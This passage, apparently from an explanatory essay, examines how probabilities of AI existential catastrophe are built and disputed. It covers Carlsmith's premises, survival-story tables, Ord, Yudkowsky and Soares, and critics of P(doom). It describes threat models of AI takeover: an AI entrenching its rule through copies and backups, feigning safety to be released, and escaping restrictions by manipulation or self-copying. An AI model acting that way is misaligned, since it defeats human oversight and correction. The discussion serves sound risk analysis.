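About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives overall only if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. That assumption about AI is generous, and the threshold would be lower if AI prevented fewer deaths. Someone who uses Bostrom's larger population figures would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction in risk.

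### Whether a loss of control would be permanent

An AI that took control without killing everyone would cause an existential catastrophe only if people could never recover from it. This condition matters because MacAskill thinks humanity would survive as a species in most cases where AI disempowers it. A temporary loss of control, as in the hacking that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, would not be an existential catastrophe.

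MacAskill and Assadi explain how a more powerful AI could make its rule permanent. Human dictators die, and their successors may have other ideas, but an AI could make exact copies of itself, keep backups in many places, and compare itself with older versions to check that its goals had not changed. It could therefore enforce a constitution indefinitely, whether people or the AI had written it. If AI also made it possible to settle space, the huge distances between stars might make territory much easier to defend than to attack, so the first groups to arrive could keep what they had taken. MacAskill and Assadi believe some permanent arrangement of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction.

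One reader who discussed their summary was not convinced that an AI's values would stay fixed. As an AI kept learning about the world, new evidence could change how it pursued its goals, and new experiences could change what the concepts in those goals meant to it. The reader added that rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, which over a long enough time might give others a chance to escape. An exact copy of a program can also behave differently in circumstances its makers never tested. These are good reasons to doubt that one regime would last for billions of years, but weaker reasons to expect people to regain control, because an AI whose values changed might become no friendlier.

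People would have their best chance of recovery early on, while the AI still depended on human workers who could refuse to work or sabotage its equipment.

Some people believe that the effects of everything except extinction fade in the very long run. MacAskill and Assadi point out that, on this view, someone who cared only about the survival of the civilisation humans started would have no reason to prioritise AI safety, because an AI that replaced humanity would carry that civilisation on. To treat an AI takeover as an existential catastrophe, a person has to believe that its effects would last and that the AI would use its power much worse than people would.

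The probability of permanently losing control is the probability of losing control multiplied by the probability that the loss would be permanent. If there were a 20% chance that people would lose control and a 50% chance that they could never regain it once they lost it, the chance of permanent loss would be 10%. A forecaster who used 20% as the chance of permanent loss would be assuming that every loss of control is irreversible.

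For anyone who counts only people now alive, a much shorter loss of control could be effectively permanent. Sixty years under machines that no one could switch off would last the rest of a thirty-year-old's life, even if her grandchildren eventually regained control.

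## The case that an AI catastrophe is likely, and how the figures are built

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He assigned values to six probabilities and multiplied them together. Carlsmith is a philosopher who was then working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds AI safety research.

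### Carlsmith's six premises

His argument is about systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Such systems are called "advanced agents" here.

An advanced agent with almost any goal has a reason to seek power, because money, computers and freedom from interference would help it achieve that goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith thinks it makes AI unlike other dangerous technologies, because an agent with the wrong goal would try to defeat the people who wanted to stop it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

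Each probability in the table assumes that everything in the rows above it has happened.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced agents are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some agents seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
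| The power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility is his own forecast of AI progress. He expects strong incentives because planning seems useful for many jobs, but allows 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised programs will do those jobs instead.

He found the difficulty of building safe agents much harder to judge. Developers reward behaviour they can measure, without directly choosing or understanding the goals that result. But training against power-seeking may work well, and tests may catch most dangerous systems before anyone uses them. An agent could pretend to be safe, but only if it cared about being released, expected to gain from pretending and went undetected.

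If safe agents turn out to be much harder to build, Carlsmith expects less responsible developers to use unsafe ones, and others to follow for fear of being left behind. He also expects smaller accidents to give some warning. A trillion-dollar loss would be about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people would have strong reason to prevent it, and they might also recover from it. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that a bad enough AI failure could lead to bans on some kinds of AI.

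Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to the product for disasters that don't fit all six premises. He thinks humanity will probably avoid catastrophe, and he doesn't treat it as likely just because it is possible. He gives each premise a probability, so a critic can see which probability to dispute.

He also gives reasons to distrust the result. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and the friends and colleagues he discusses AI with most are heavily selected for being worried about it.

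### How far the total moves

Small changes to the values make a large difference. Adding ten percentage points to each, and capping the last at 100%, gives:

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.127

Raising the probability of each of the six premises by about ten points gives about 13%, two and a half times the original 5%. Subtracting ten points from each gives 1.6%. Yet few people could say whether they were 40% or 50% confident that, for example, safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones.

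When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with values of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between the two versions.

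In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he left the six values in the report unchanged. Someone who kept his other four values but was certain that advanced agents will be feasible, and that people will have strong incentives to build them, would get 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or 9.9%. Rapid progress in AI could therefore account for most of the increase. A figure well above 10% also requires more pessimism about whether people can control the agents or recover from their failures, or a larger allowance for disasters outside the six premises.

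By November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future. He gave no date by which this would happen, so the estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, and doing so had made him more pessimistic. As he sees it, the plan is either to get lucky, because the problem turns out to need no great scientific advance, or to have weaker AIs solve it for us. Those AIs might make mistakes that people can't detect, or might be working against people.

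Other people have assigned their own probabilities to the six premises. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah estimated the risk at 3% without looking at Carlsmith's numbers, and later thought 4% was closer. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed far more. The philosopher David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the risk above 77%.

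Most of the gap between Thorstad's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from two premises. Thorstad gave a 0.1% chance that safe agents would be much harder to build and a 0.5% chance that the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith gave 40% for each. These two differences alone make Thorstad's total lower by a factor of 32,000.

Thorstad (2026) has since developed part of his case in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish what the argument for existential risk needs. Showing that power would be useful for most goals does not show that the AI systems companies actually build will try to take enough of it to disempower humanity. If that gap remains open, Carlsmith's values for the middle premises are too high. But assigning that step a probability of 0.1% also takes a good deal of confidence.

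### Four ways to survive

Carlsmith multiplies the steps that lead to disaster. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, instead list the ways in which humanity might be saved:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds an extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to one.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
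- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of doom by multiplying the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the previous safeguards have failed.

They see a serious difficulty with every story. Companies are putting enormous amounts of talent and money into overcoming the technical barriers. A ban would need the whole world to agree, although each country would gain by continuing to develop AI. Powerful AIs may come into conflict with people over resources and attempts to control them. The more powerful an AI becomes, the more reliable its oversight has to be.

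Their table shows how much the estimated chance of catastrophe depends on the reader's optimism. The first four columns of figures give the chance that each safeguard works if the ones before it have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
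| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates of the chance that each safeguard fails differ only ninefold. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's estimates and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They argue that someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus happens must also be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to keep the risk below 5%.

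Their 5% and Carlsmith's cover different periods and outcomes. They look ahead a few thousand years, while he stops at 2070, and a technical barrier is much more likely to last for fifty years than for three thousand. They also count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as doom. They would not count a world in which AIs held political power but left people considerable personal freedom, although Carlsmith would probably call it disempowerment.

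The total also depends on the list being complete. A fifth safeguard that nobody had thought of, with an even chance of working, would halve every figure in the last column. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that readers could add a category for other survival stories, but doubt that it would save the strong optimist's position.

The success of one safeguard can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. An analyst who judged oversight and a ban separately would miss this effect.

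They claim that asking for survival stories shifts the burden of proof onto sceptics, who then have to explain how humanity will be saved. Asking for these stories is useful for anyone whose confidence rests on a vague sense that something will prevent a catastrophe. But who has the burden of proof doesn't affect the calculation. A sceptic who has good evidence for one safeguard can reject the conclusion without addressing the other three.

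### Ord's one in ten

The philosopher Toby Ord produced one of the most quoted figures by a much simpler method. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten, the largest part of his one-in-six estimate for all causes together. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents these figures as probabilities of human extinction by 2100. This shows how easily the outcome can change when a figure is cited, since Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which people could in principle survive.

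Ord started from what he took to be the general view among experts, that AI had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His overall estimate of a one in ten chance of catastrophe from AI then implies a one in five chance if such AI arrives. He supported the one in five figure with an argument rather than a calculation. Researchers don't know how to align such systems with human values, and he thought nobody should be shocked if agents that outperformed us at everything inherited our future.

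That argument gives good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish a probability of one in five specifically. People aren't shocked when a die lands on six, a one in six chance, and they might not be very shocked by something that happens one time in fifty. Ord presented his figures as rough orders of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low, so his one in ten covers anything from about 3% to 30%. His figures also allow for the efforts people would make to reduce the danger, so someone who expects little effort should start from a higher number.

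Ord's two-part estimate is easy to update. A reader who is now sure that AI will outperform people at almost everything this century, and who accepts his one-in-five chance of catastrophe if it does, would double his figure to 20%.

Someone can also start with a total probability and choose values for the steps to match it. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists illustrative values for four steps beside the published totals of several well-known people, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who put the risk below 0.01%. These values can show what someone with LeCun's total might believe, but they add no support for the total if they were chosen to match it.

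### Catastrophe as the default

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares said Carlsmith's original 5% estimate was far too low. In 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it is close to certain that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.

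Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how developers make AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern system until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals by hand. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception and drink artificially sweetened soda.

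A superintelligence with goals that nobody intended could endanger people without hating them, because it would have other uses for the energy and materials they need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would win any conflict, even if nobody can say how. Someone who plays chess against a strong computer program can likewise predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves.

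People would also have to get a superintelligence right the first time, since nobody would survive to learn from a failure. Space probes pose a similar problem because engineers cannot bring them back for repairs after launch.

"Default" can mean what happens if nobody intervenes or what will probably happen. A newborn baby left alone will die within days, but nearly all babies live because somebody looks after them, so death is the default only in the first sense. To show that catastrophe is probable, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show both that doing nothing would be fatal and that people won't do what is needed. They make part of that case by arguing that no current method would be enough, which is why they want governments to stop the work altogether. The probability of extinction then also depends on whether governments listen. If there were a 40% chance that anyone would build superintelligence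 and a 95% chance that it would then kill everyone, the overall risk would be 38%.

The claim that building a superintelligence would be fatal depends on four others. Training would have to fail to give the AI acceptable goals, which include slightly wrong goals that would still leave people alive. An AI that cared about humanity even a little might spare it, since keeping eight billion people alive would take a tiny share of its resources. Developers would have to learn too little from accidents with weaker systems, or ignore them. Human defences and rival AIs would both have to be too weak to stop a hostile AI. To be 95% sure that all four claims are true, a person has to be nearly 99% sure of each, given the others.

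The comparison with evolution supports the claim about training, but not to that level. Evolution had no foresight and could not inspect what it was making, while developers can test a system, change it and start again. Carlsmith raises a similar problem for the popular comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans because we are more intelligent. Chimpanzees did not steer human evolution, and they never controlled the fate of mice despite being much cleverer. He still thinks the broader worry is reasonable, and in a shorter version of his report he describes AI companies as trying to build something like "a second advanced species".

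In reply to the demand for near certainty about every step, Soares argues that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. People might have to recognise the danger in time, slow down, find a way to control superintelligence, and make sure that every developer uses it. If each step has even odds, humanity has a 6.25% chance of survival and about a 94% chance of destruction. The moderate optimist in *AI Survival Stories* also gave even odds to four things, but got a 6.25% chance of destruction.

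The two calculations differ over whether humanity needs one success or four. If a good alignment method would save us even without a ban or oversight, the survival stories have the right structure. If alignment works only when everyone adopts it, and everyone will adopt it only when governments force them to, Soares is closer to the truth. How the safeguards depend on each other is a factual question that neither calculation settles.

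### Mueller's twenty barriers

Mueller, who complains that officials avoid estimating likelihood, used the same method to reach a reassuring answer. In Issues in Science and Technology, he divided the most plausible route to a terrorist atomic bomb into twenty barriers. The terrorists would have to bribe insiders to smuggle out uranium, avoid being cheated or betrayed, move the uranium across borders, and set up a machine shop. They would then have to recruit skilled people whose absence nobody would notice, and get a bomb weighing a ton or more to its target.

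Mueller says that giving the terrorists even odds at every barrier favours them heavily. He thinks one in three is somewhat more realistic:

(1/2)²⁰ = about 1 in 1 million

(1/3)²⁰ = about 1 in 3.5 billion

Lowering the terrorists' chance of passing each barrier from a half to a third makes their overall chance of success more than 3,000 times smaller. Raising it has a similarly large effect. With a 90% chance at each barrier they would succeed 12% of the time, and with a 95% chance they would succeed 36% of the time.

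In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) found that expert estimates of the probability of nuclear terrorism differed by up to nine orders of magnitude, a factor of a billion. Mueller's estimate was at the low end, and the political scientist Graham Allison, at the high end, thought an attack more likely than not. The paper lists both figures as annual probabilities, but Mueller's is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and Allison's covers the following decade. The disagreement is still enormous after correcting for this, because even a hundred attempts in a decade, each with a one in a million chance of success, would give only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack.

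Another expert, Matthew Bunn, also multiplied the probabilities of a chain of steps, and got a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, or a little over 3% a year. He estimated that terrorists who tried to buy nuclear material on the black market had a 20% chance of getting it. As Downes and Hobbs point out, he had evidence from only two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and neither had succeeded.

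Mueller, Bunn and Carlsmith all break a frightening event into steps, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply. Mueller's result is tiny partly because he used twenty steps. If he had grouped them into four stages (getting the uranium, moving it, building the bomb and delivering it) and again given the terrorists even odds at each, their chance of success would have been 6.25%. Even odds at all twenty steps imply only about a 3% chance of completing each five-step stage, but someone who considers only the four stages may find even odds just as natural for each stage.

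Downes and Hobbs also object that engineers developed these chains for machines such as nuclear reactors, whose parts fail at measurable rates. Terrorists learn and adapt, so when a government blocks one route they look for another. An advanced agent would presumably do the same. Mueller's twenty barriers all lie on one route, and he has to argue separately that other routes, such as stealing a finished bomb, are even less promising. This is less of a problem for Carlsmith because his premises describe results, such as permanent disempowerment, without saying how the AI would bring them about.

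### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of making an event look improbable by dividing it into many steps. In August 2015, for example, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president, and even odds at each gave him about a 2% chance. Trump won the nomination. His win doesn't prove the 2% estimate wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages usually has a better than even chance of surviving the sixth.

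Carlsmith discusses three ways that multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can go wrong. One is that people may fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier steps had already happened. Mueller's twenty barriers to terrorism show how much this can matter. Suppose half of all terrorist groups are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each barrier, while the other half are clumsy and have a 10% chance. A randomly chosen group has a 50% chance at any one barrier, but most groups that pass the first are skilled, so the average chance at the second for those groups is 82%. The chance that a randomly chosen group passes all twenty is about 6%, roughly 60,000 times the result of multiplying twenty 50% chances together.

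People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step can't give more than a 35% chance to an event with ten steps, even if the event is almost certain. And the event may happen even if one of the steps doesn't, which is why Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound. For instance, researchers might build dangerous agents out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive.

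Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, seems to have felt this tension. His values for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The multiple-stage fallacy was among his concerns.

Breaking arguments into steps can still be useful despite the fallacy, because some events need many things to happen, and a forecaster who guesses the overall probability directly may overlook them. A believer in any elaborate prediction could also use Yudkowsky's warning as an excuse to dismiss a critic who had found twenty real obstacles.

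People make the opposite error when they list only the routes to disaster. Someone might think of twenty ways AI could destroy humanity, such as an engineered virus, an accidental war or a slow loss of political control. If they give each a 5% chance because they hesitate to go lower, and treat them as independent, the chance that at least one happens is 64%. Reluctance to use extreme numbers, which makes a long chain of steps look impossible, also makes disaster look almost inevitable when the list of routes is long. The list may also count one danger several times, and it leaves out everything people would do in response.

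Calculating the chance of survival as well as the chance of catastrophe can expose errors in an estimate. Suppose a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the steps to disaster and gets a 10% chance of catastrophe, then multiplies the probabilities of everything that has to go right and gets a 30% chance of survival. The two should add up to 100%, so she has either left out some routes to one outcome or the other, or set some probabilities too low. Carlsmith restated his argument as a case for survival and got about 95%, but he had chosen the probabilities to match his original ones, so the two results were bound to be consistent.

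## The objection that these figures carry no information

A forecaster's probabilities of catastrophe and survival can be consistent, adding up to 100%, even if she guessed both. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think everyone who estimates the probability of extinction from AI is guessing. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that the warnings contain probabilities but deny that governments can use them.

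Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind academics making forecasts of AI catastrophe, or companies using them for private decisions. They think governments are different, because a government may restrict people's freedom on the strength of a forecast and owes those people an explanation. If two professors announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing their evidence. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by citing past frequencies, by presenting a model, or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three methods fail for AI.

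### No past cases to count

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as drivers of the same age in the same city. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for political events. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters for two decades, suggested classing a Greek exit with failed negotiations or with withdrawals from international agreements.

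People have proposed estimating the risk from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through them would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe current systems rather than the ones people fear.

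*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records two speakers who think a probability is valid only if the event has happened before and its mechanism is known. That standard would rule out probabilities for almost anything new. Narayanan and Kapoor are less strict. They say uniqueness is a matter of degree, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, whose *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends probabilities for one-off events.

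### No model to calculate from

Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids even though no asteroid has ever wiped out humanity. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how much rarer larger ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to end farming worldwide.

Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it must perform about as many operations as a brain. Even if they are right, their estimates only help predict when someone could build such a system, not whether people would lose control of it.

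It may be impossible to build a model that answers that question. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but ask what a model would need to include to test the argument for it.

They explain their method with an example in which Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob objects that it is pointing straight at the Moon, which will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model can get many details wrong and still test Bob's argument, but not if it leaves out the Moon's motion, however precise it is about everything else.

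The argument for extinction is that people can't specify exactly what they value, that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would gain by taking its surroundings apart for resources, that people need those surroundings to live, and that a powerful enough AI would get round any restrictions. To test it, Kovarik and colleagues think a model must be a serious attempt to represent reality and have these features:

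- Things people care about, such as being alive, arise from simpler parts. An AI that chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" tests nothing.
- The AI can change or dismantle almost anything around it.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The AI has at least one way round its restrictions, such as manipulating people, copying itself, tampering with physical barriers, or using something its designers didn't know about.

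Experts can work out the best strategy for some versions of poker, which lack most of these features, and prove the answer correct. No team could do the same for an AI in the real world, which has all of them. Each added feature makes a model harder to analyse, so a model with all of them might be too complex for a rigorous result. Researchers could run experiments instead, but these might eventually require building the kind of AI they were worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current science might be unable to establish whether the danger of extinction from AI is real.

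They say only that it might be, and they acknowledge that researchers could divide the problem into parts simple enough to study. For example, testing whether an AI will copy itself to another computer doesn't require a model of civilisation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) similarly recommends tracing the causal pathways from a hazard to the harm and estimating how likely each scenario is. This can reduce the uncertainty, but the estimate for any step that involves an AI far more capable than those already tested will still depend on judgment. A proof of the hypothesis wouldn't supply a probability either, because the hypothesis concerns an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, and nobody knows whether one can exist.

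### Judgment without a track record

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats P(doom) as a serious measure, but acknowledges that no standard method exists for calculating it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the low estimates from generalist forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. Forecasters suggested, for example, that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

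Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to superintelligence, so a forecaster's past success may not justify trusting an estimate she can't explain. Narayanan and Kapoor add that overestimating rare events hardly hurts a forecaster's track record. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasts differ on only about one question in a hundred. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between each forecast and what happened, the better forecaster would need about a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead.

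That result depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If her 1% estimates were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%, so a test made up entirely of rare events would soon reveal that her estimates are too high. It still wouldn't show how well she judges AI, so the unfamiliarity of the subject is the more serious problem.

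Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, and in AI safety circles a high P(doom) can be a way to show commitment. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might guess too low, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. That may be a good rule for deciding who must justify a policy, but it isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high.

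### How a number can hide a possibility

Some critics suspect that a stated probability of AI catastrophe reflects only a belief that catastrophe is possible. Critics more often complain that warnings about AI leave out likelihood altogether. A researcher who can't rule out extinction might say 10% because 0% seems arrogant and 50% hysterical. According to Axios, a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A reader may then multiply the 10% by eight billion people and get 800 million expected deaths, which applies sound probabilistic reasoning to a number that came from possibilistic reasoning.

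Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains why such figures easily mislead listeners. Most of the probabilities people hear, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving an operation, come from an established procedure, so they assume an expert's figure does too. A client whose financial adviser gave her portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust would be angry to learn that the adviser had guessed.

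The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a milder example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026). He says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position, but also writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The arithmetic is right and he states the condition. But nobody has shown that mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much, and a reader who remembers only the eight million forgets that the figure depends on this assumption, a mistake Nordmann complained that people make.

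Someone who weighs reasons for and against catastrophe and settles on 10% is still estimating its likelihood, even if she is guessing and does it badly. Carlsmith's six premises let readers see what he weighed. To support her claim that such numbers are baseless, Shendruk would need to show that none of these considerations bears on how likely catastrophe is.

### Refusing to give a number

Price used the space shuttle to argue that the lack of objective odds is a matter of degree, and that people who have to make a decision must work with rough odds. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it is a matter of degree, but they think AI is further from familiar cases than any political event is.

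Avoiding probabilities is harder for them when they recommend policies. In their 2024 essay, they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, replied there that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

They partly answer this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. Early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers are examples. But they also want governments to promote open models and competition, cautiously, while admitting that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. Suppose that openness gains 1 if superintelligence never arrives and loses 100 if it does. If *q* is the probability that it arrives,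 openness is worth having when:

(1 − *q*) × 1 > *q* × 100

This is true only if *q* is below about 1%. Anyone who supports openness and accepts those gains and losses is acting as if *q* were that low, whether or not she says so.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the 1 and the 100 are as uncertain as *q*. They do say that each policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size. But then a government has to make three rough judgments instead of one, whether or not it writes them down.

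*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their later essay, offers a better defence based on legitimacy. It argues that governments need a stronger justification for restricting people before any harm has appeared, especially people who would not cause it. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. A government can follow that principle without estimating P(doom), as long as it accepts that it may act too late if the danger is real.

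Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that stating probabilities also lets others keep track of who has been right about AI progress. That works for questions that can be answered within a year or two, but not for extinction.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who finds a single number too precise can give a range, also called an imprecise probability. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%. She thinks this is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as getting heads in one.

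Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates what people know from what they don't. In one example, only three sides of a die are visible, one marked with a star and two blank, so between one and four of its six sides have a star. He calls the minimum probability of rolling a star, 1/6, the "Belief" in a star and the maximum, 4/6, its "Plausibility". Someone who went only by the visible sides would put the probability at 1/3.

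Under Lohn's method, an expert's 25% chance of catastrophe could mean that she is 25% certain it will happen and 75% certain it won't. It could also mean that she is 0.1% certain it will happen and 0.3% certain it won't, with the remaining 99.6% representing ignorance. The estimate is still 25% because 0.1 is a quarter of 0.1 + 0.3. A policymaker should expect her to change her mind much more readily in the second case.

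The difference also matters when combining experts' estimates. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another, working independently, is 20% certain. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, a standard rule gives about 4%. Lohn concedes that his method is still an attempt to quantify the unknowable, but it would at least make the experts explain what they meant.

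A wide range can be enough to make a decision. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 20%, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100,000 units. A government is considering a testing programme that would cut the risk by a tenth, and a long halt that would cut it by half.

| | Cost | Benefit if risk is 0.1% | Benefit if risk is 20% | Worth it if risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing programme | 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.01% |
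| Long halt | 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 2% |

Testing is worth the money anywhere in the range, so the government can go ahead with it without settling the argument about P(doom). The halt is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%. It would be a bad choice at 0.1% and a very good one at 20%, and because the range includes both figures, it doesn't settle whether the halt is justified.

Weighting the two ends of the range, 0.1% and 20%, could give an answer. If they are equally likely to be right, the average risk is about 10% and the halt is worthwhile. If 0.1% is 95% likely to be right, the average is 1.1% and the halt isn't. But the weights would be guesses, and Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns against relying on such averages when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His own best estimate was 1.6%, but he preferred to show the whole spread of possible risks.

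Narayanan and Kapoor could object to the range. If the true risk were one in a million, the testing programme would cost 1 and bring a benefit of only 0.01. The government therefore has to defend the 0.1% limit, just as it would have to defend a single estimate. It could avoid this by choosing tests that are useful even if the risk is negligible, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### What would show that an estimate means something

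An informative estimate should change when the conditions change. A forecaster can say how likely catastrophe is if companies build superintelligence by 2035, if they don't build it this century, or if governments agree to a halt. These estimates should also be consistent with her overall estimate. If she thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, gives a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, and sees no danger otherwise, her overall estimate should be 10%. Someone who says 10% under every condition is probably just expressing a general feeling. Estimates should also respond to events, such as the hacking by Anthropic's models, although two forecasters with different expectations could reasonably revise theirs in opposite directions.

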